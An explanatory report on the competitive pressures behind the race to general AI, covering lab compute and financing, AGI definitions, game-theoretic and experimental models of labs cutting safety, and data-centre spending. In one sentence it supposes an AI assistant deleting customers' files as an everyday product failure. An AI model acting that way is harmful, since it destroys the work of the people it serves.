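# How money, prestige and political power shape the race to general AI

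## What the labs compete for and how it could change the course of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. A few companies, almost all American or Chinese, are competing to build such systems. A lab is a company, or a division of a larger company, that does this work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them.

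The leading lab stands to gain a great deal of money, scientific standing and political influence. Those rewards could bring AGI sooner and change what sort of AI arrives. Their effect is hard to establish because other factors also drive AI development. A lab's founders may believe in the technology, its customers may want it, and chips improve every year whoever is ahead.

### The labs and their suppliers

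Five American-owned labs stand out. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and serves around a billion users. Anthropic makes Claude and went public in November 2026. The other three are part of much larger companies: Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, which makes Grok. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026).

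All five depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated how much compute each lab was using in December 2025. It measured compute in units of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Lab | Owner | Compute in use, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) |
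|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors and others | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Shareholders, since November 2026 including the public | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| xAI | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been first. The order by revenue has since changed. Pejic, who writes about technology investing, reports in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $10 billion. Pejic concludes that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. That seems premature, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

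China's notable labs include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They still rely on Nvidia's chips while they explore domestic ones, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs. Some suppliers also compete with their customers, so they profit from the race even when their own labs are losing. Google leases TPUs to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

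### How money becomes capability

Better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". Outside investment lets a lab enter the loop before it has the revenue.

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme. To provide the chips, a company set up only for this deal is borrowing up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks. It buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments, which depend on revenue it has yet to earn, repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have the chips as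 collateral, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not cover and which is repaid last.

Chips alone do not make a better model. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two combine:

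software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this equation, a lab that doubles its compute and keeps the same research labour makes about 1.37 times as much progress. Doubling only the labour gives about 1.46 times as much, and doubling both gives twice as much. One modeller chose these exponents, but with other exponents each input would still be worth more when the other is plentiful, so a lab with many chips has good reason to pay heavily for researchers. Most research compute goes on experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the finished model, took only a minority of research spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

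The link from models to revenue has been strong lately. You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They suggest that programs able to write software with little supervision passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025. They are less sure how long such growth can last, because part of it comes from people adopting existing abilities, and that part will run out. Much of the money goes back into compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

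The loop needs lenders to stay confident. Epoch AI judged in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Two months later, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. In November the commentator Nick Patience noted that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15% at market prices, a sign that investors saw a high risk of default. He also noted that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity depended on financing that its supplier had yet to find. The two views are compatible, because lenders may trust a contract backed by Google or Broadcom but avoid a smaller firm without such a backer.

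### Where the finish line lies

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's cloud division describes it as AI with human-like intelligence that "can perform any intellectual task that a human can". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes both definitions and remarks that such concepts are often ill-defined.

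The two definitions could classify the same machine differently. OpenAI's requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google's requires it only to match them, but at every intellectual task. A system that outperformed accountants, programmers and lawyers but failed at some puzzle a child can solve might meet OpenAI's definition and not Google's. Anthropic avoids the term in its mission statement and uses "advanced AI" instead. Meta has named its lab after superintelligence, a more advanced stage that would come later. Google defines superintelligence even more loosely, as AI that surpasses human intelligence, without specifying by how much or at which tasks.

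OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the passage leaves OpenAI plenty of room to say that a rival is not close enough, or not safety-conscious enough, for the commitment to apply.

### Money, prestige and political power

Money reaches a lab and its people through revenue, a higher valuation and shares. A valuation is the value of the whole company, calculated from the price investors pay for part of it. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports, citing one person, that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion after it raised $11 billion. The investors who set that figure bought less than one per cent of the company. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5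 trillion in November. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the November sale it sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before costs, and that existing holders sold about 24 million more for about $2 billion. Staff who hold shares gain when the valuation rises, so a decision that might lower it could cost them money.

Pejic describes how a valuation can also trap a company. If OpenAI sold shares to the public below its last private price, it would raise less cash and make its claims about its future less convincing. A lab in that position has a motive to produce impressive results soon, although Pejic offers no evidence that OpenAI has changed its research for this reason.

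Prestige consists of prizes, credit for discoveries, and the standing that attracts researchers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such credit goes mostly to whoever is first. A lab that solves a famous problem a week late may get little notice, even though a lab that comes second in sales can still be worth more than a trillion dollars. Prestige also affects the labour term in Tadepalli's equation, since some researchers care more about the work and their colleagues than about a larger salary.

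A lab's political power begins with access to officials. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google, Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai, attended a White House meeting on AI with President Trump. Such access can become influence over rules. Anthropic, for example, has asked American regulators to clarify when labs may coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Like much lobbying, this request may serve both the public and the company, which makes the company's motives hard to judge.

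A larger prize is the power that AGI might give whoever controls it. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says the United States and China are in a contest over AI that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". A small group might also use AI to seize power within a country, and Felstead cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how this could happen. A government or lab that believes control of AGI would be decisive might see almost no value in coming second, and so accept risks that no amount of revenue would justify. That belief is a forecast, though, and people can act on it even if it is wrong.

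### Speed and direction

The course of AI can change in speed, meaning how soon a given ability arrives, or in direction, meaning which abilities and uses the labs pursue and how much safety work they do. Racing can involve either, since it means going faster or spending less on safety than a lab would if it had no rivals. Economists have built formal models of racing. Its opposite is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

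More money does not necessarily mean faster research, because customers and researchers use the same chips. Research took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025, when research and serving users each took about half. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, so the amount used for research still grew. But a lab short of chips might have to choose between serving its current customers and developing its next model.

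The clearest prediction about the direction of AI is that labs will do too little safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this will happen because labs pay for the research up front while their rivals share in the results, and that a fight for market share further unbalances their research spending. The argument applies less to failures that hurt customers, who can take their business elsewhere if an AI assistant deletes their files. The market does much less to punish a catastrophe that falls on people who never bought the product. Competition could therefore produce AI that is reliable in daily use but poorly guarded against rare disasters. Trout recommends an insurance mandate and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so the recommendation calls for some caution, but the economics of shared research benefits is standard.

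Few figures are available to test this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. Research led by AI systems took about 12%. One week at one lab can't show a trend, and some safety work needs people more than chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. If so, competition already affects how Anthropic divides its resources, though the company does not say by how much.

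### What counts as evidence

If a lab speeds up just after a rival's success, rivalry may have caused the change, or both labs may have received a new chip around the same time. Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. For example, lenders assembled much of the money for Anthropic's programme in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so the jump cannot have prompted those loans, though the hope of it may have.

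Emails, budgets and minutes record the reasons people gave one another at the time, when they had less reason to polish them. These documents mostly reach the public through lawsuits and leaks, so somebody has usually chosen which ones to show. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but those with a stake in the case can still remember selectively. A prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, is more trustworthy than a press release because investors can sue over false statements in it.

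Comparing labs can show whether different pressures lead to different behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can draw on their parent companies' profits. If the need to please investors drives some behaviour, that behaviour should be weaker at Google. When labs that differ in size, country and business still act alike, the cause is probably the work itself. For example, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spend most of their research compute on experiments. There are so few labs, however, that no such comparison can settle much on its own.

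Even with good access, estimates can be disputed. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replied that more productive researchers give a lab a reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli counted that extra compute separately and put AI's share below half. The disagreement matters because limits on research compute would slow a lab more if Tadepalli is right.

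Lab leaders' public statements are weaker evidence than any of this, because they also reach investors, recruits, customers and regulators, whose favour the lab needs. On 10 June 2026 Amodei argued again that governments should be able to block AI systems too dangerous to build. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom unveiled the financing for Anthropic's chips the same day, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). A cynic can read the warning as cover for the expansion, while a more sympathetic reader can answer that asking for rules while building is consistent, because a lab that slows down alone merely falls behind. The speech fits both readings equally well. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests or when outsiders can check it. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators enough access to monitor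 figures such as its 6%.

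## What models and experiments say about racing

Nobody can observe how today's labs would behave without rivals, so researchers study simplified races. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, work out its best choice, and then change one thing, such as the number of competitors. One research team has also had people play such a race against each other.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

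*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model that much of the later work cites. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

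A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the follower can accept second place, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth at most s − Δ. The follower stays behind as long as

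s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.4 and still stay ahead, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by dropping to a safety level of 0.2, which is worth no more to it than second place (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's highest workable safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The risk grows even though neither team has become less skilled or wants a disaster, because the follower has less to lose by cutting safety and the leader has to cut its own safety further to stay ahead.

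Money, prestige and political power would all enter this model through e, the level of enmity between competitors. Second place can still pay well, so e might be fairly low in a race for money alone. A race for scientific credit or the balance of power would push e towards 1. But Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate e for any real competitor. Their model also has no dates, so it can show labs cutting safety but not how much sooner AI would arrive.

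The danger also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. For two teams with enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
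| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

In every version of the model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but such a team usually loses.

Extra teams generally raise the chance of disaster, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. When every team's capability is known and µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five raises that chance from 67% to 83%. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because extra teams then make a weak, reckless winner less likely.

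### A race measured in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the race unfolds over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever it decides.

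The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability. The term with k is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it grows with the speed of progress. Both h and k rise as models improve. S is safety knowledge, which builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by about 64%.

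Slowing down therefore has a benefit and a cost. The labs reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend more months at that level. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. For the racing labs in Gan's main case, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about the last three months.

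Each of the three labs has two reasons to hurry. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, which is worth three times what each lab keeps even if it loses. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. If all three arrived a year earlier, their odds wouldn't change, so the labs as a group gain nothing from this effort. Second, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss and ignores the other two thirds of the damage to the industry.

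Gan measures each force by how much a month's delay must lower H before a lab will accept it. Three labs deciding together would accept the delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage would require three times as much, 0.0075. The contest adds another 0.075, so a racing lab rejects any delay that lowers H by less than about 0.083, which is 33 times the group's threshold.

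| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
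| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule is set to maximise the three labs' combined profits, without counting harm to anyone else. Even so, it nearly halts capability research. The cut has to be this deep because compute keeps growing. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% would delay the end of the takeoff period by only four months. If the common rule also made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Without a limit on speed, the same safety requirement would leave the probability at 54%, because the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%.

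The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) that separate racing from the common rule. If the labs first count the damage to one another, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the damage behaves as if the prize for speed were three times as large.

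Ideally, open publication would remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Extra research would bring forward everyone's profits and danger together, so each lab would choose the same balance between them as the group would. But Gan points out that real releases come late, leave some research out and reach foreign rivals.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. A smaller cut might not slow the rivals at all. When the labs are nearly level, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's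 main case, the prize is exactly three times that amount. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the result a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, roughly the share OpenAI spent on research of all kinds in 2025, and then set the strength of the contest to whatever value would make that choice rational.

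This weakens the finding that the contest causes most of the racing. Impatience for profits and disregard for damage explained only part of the labs' assumed speed, and the rest was assigned to the contest because the model included no other force. In reality, a lab might also hurry because its founders believe in the technology or its customers want better models. The calculation better supports a narrower claim, that impatience alone cannot explain such fast development if the danger really is this high.

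The result also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, a common rule reduces it further to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, the calibration fails because impatience and ignored damage alone would push labs past the assumed research share, leaving none of that share to attribute to the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

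The calibration fails again if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest would then lead labs to settle at a research share of 50%. Each month carries so much danger that hurrying through starts to look safer, and if the contest keeps its original strength, labs choose the maximum share of 95%. Slowing down helps in the model only because safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, it would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

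### When rivals can slow down together

Each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

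A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Pacing means that the leading firm advances no faster than safety does. Whether pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. The right-hand column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcome when the firms start level with safety | Example |
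|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while permanent racing is unstable | Above 1 |

An outcome is stable here if neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. When the hazard is low, a firm would earn more by abandoning pacing. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

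In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.345 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a belief that rivals will never slow down can be self-fulfilling.

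Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With g = 0.9, the two limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader does better to keep racing, because it would lose more than it gained by waiting for safety to catch up.

In this model, a larger danger encourages restraint because the leader reduces the danger by slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, every player's payoff includes the same catastrophe term, which cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. The term cancels only if a player faces the same danger whether or not it holds back. A lab well ahead of its rivals can probably still reduce the danger by waiting, but a lab level with several others may be able to do very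 little.

The two-firm model also complicates Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay, when a new model goes on the market. During the delay, a firm can secretly race ahead and build a lasting lead. If the hazard is in the middle range and does not rise too high as the firms move away from safety, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on a lab's unreleased models could therefore help by shortening the delay. In Armstrong's model, information is dangerous because teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards. In a long race, information also lets each firm check that the other is keeping its word. Real labs watch each other for years, so the case for openness seems stronger to me than the case for secrecy, though a leader that discovers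 a rival close behind may still panic.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms keep racing because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

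In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms use some of them for precautions. In that case, a policy that severely restricts every lab's compute could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita also told UChicago Harris that firms may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

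### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online, put them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

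The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60% chance of losing everything.

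The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players facing 10% chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group after seeing their first results.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. When a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The analysis registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, gave a smaller figure of about 1.3 that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying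 may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders more likely than followers to play Unsafe again. All the factors together explained little of the variation in players' choices.

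The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which AI language models played the same game, states that only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback. A player who finishes behind keeps all the points from earlier rounds, however recklessly they played, so anyone sure of losing has no reason to play Safe. A real lab in second place, though, could still cause a catastrophe or face a lawsuit.

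Pham and colleagues extended the game to as many as five players and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. The seven AI models that played it followed very different strategies, and some could recite the rules but lost track of the score. This makes the models poor stand-ins for companies, so the result is only weak evidence against the theoretical finding that adding rivals increases the danger.

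The human experiment applies only partly to companies. Every player had one rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more careful without competition. The players, 44% of them from South Africa, were individuals making quick choices over about nine rounds, while a lab has a board, lawyers and months to decide. The players' choices also could not harm anyone outside the game. The copying, if it is real, is the result most likely to matter for labs, because it is how two competitors in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range would end up racing.

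### Customers, courts and reputation

Simple models of a race leave out some reasons companies have to be careful. Customers abandon unreliable products, courts award damages, and a bad reputation drives away business. Competition also does not always speed up innovation. Fernández Domingos and Han cite economic research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

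Trout gives two further reasons why these pressures are weaker against catastrophes than against everyday product failures. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not deter it. A serious accident at one lab would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the careless lab would bear only part of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. It also warns that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

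The formal models include little incentive for a company to be careful beyond its own loss in a catastrophe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more safety always lowers a team's score, so no customer chooses a team because it is careful. Gan leaves out revenue from customers and losses beyond the labs' own value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend only on capability until a disaster occurs, although they note that pacing would be easier if firms counted the harm to society. All three models may therefore exaggerate how far labs would neglect everyday reliability, which customers notice and pay for. Leaving out customer pressure matters less for rare catastrophes, where it is weak anyway.

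The experiment comes closest to including such a penalty, because a reckless winner could lose everything. Players took more risks when the maximum chance of this loss was 10% than when it was 60%, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference. If companies behaved the same way, some liability would make them more careful, but beyond a certain point harsher penalties might have no further effect.

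## The spending on data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres the labs depend on. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' combined capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) was over $210 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from the companies' results that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

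| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three figures. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

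The companies have promised to spend far more in later years. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg count, puts the commitments of these four companies and Oracle at over $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion of that is rent on future leases and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. The total is rough because some contracts run for decades and the companies count differently. For example, Meta includes parts for consumer gadgets, and Alphabet and Amazon include licences for films and other content.

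Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed to spend the most. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started. Three months earlier, the company's commitments came to about $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

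Investors can easily overlook these promises, because a lease that has not begun does not yet count as a debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares such a lease to a family's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers. The family must pay, but a bank would not treat the agreement like a mortgage. Murugaboopathy, a Reuters journalist, counted $1.09 trillion of such leases in August 2026, nearly four times the lease debts already in the five companies' accounts.

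Much of the spending goes to Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data-centre sales made up $107.6 billion of the revenue. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of those sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds and other businesses accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as the year before. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, without any sales of data-centre chips to China.

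Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 2.1-fold over the latest year, so most of the growth in compute seems to come from buyers spending more, and a smaller part from chips delivering more computing power per dollar. The comparison is rough because Nvidia is only one supplier, but it suggests that compute would be growing much more slowly without the building boom.

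### Who pays

Profits from advertising and cloud computing used to cover these costs comfortably. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the following year. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Alphabet is very profitable, but in one quarter it spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment while its businesses generated $42.3 billion in cash, a gap of $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, far more than it needed to fill the gap. A year earlier it had been buying back its own shares. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut,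 2026) notes that Alphabet had also announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's old company.

Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. It also plans to sell a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). This would raise cash without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company.

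Oracle has less profit to draw on. It expects negative free cash flow until 2028, and it plans to ask suppliers to wait for payment and customers to pay in advance.

The labs also raise money from other investors. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, mostly enter the race this way. For example, Singapore's fund GIC co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round.

### Sellers who finance their customers

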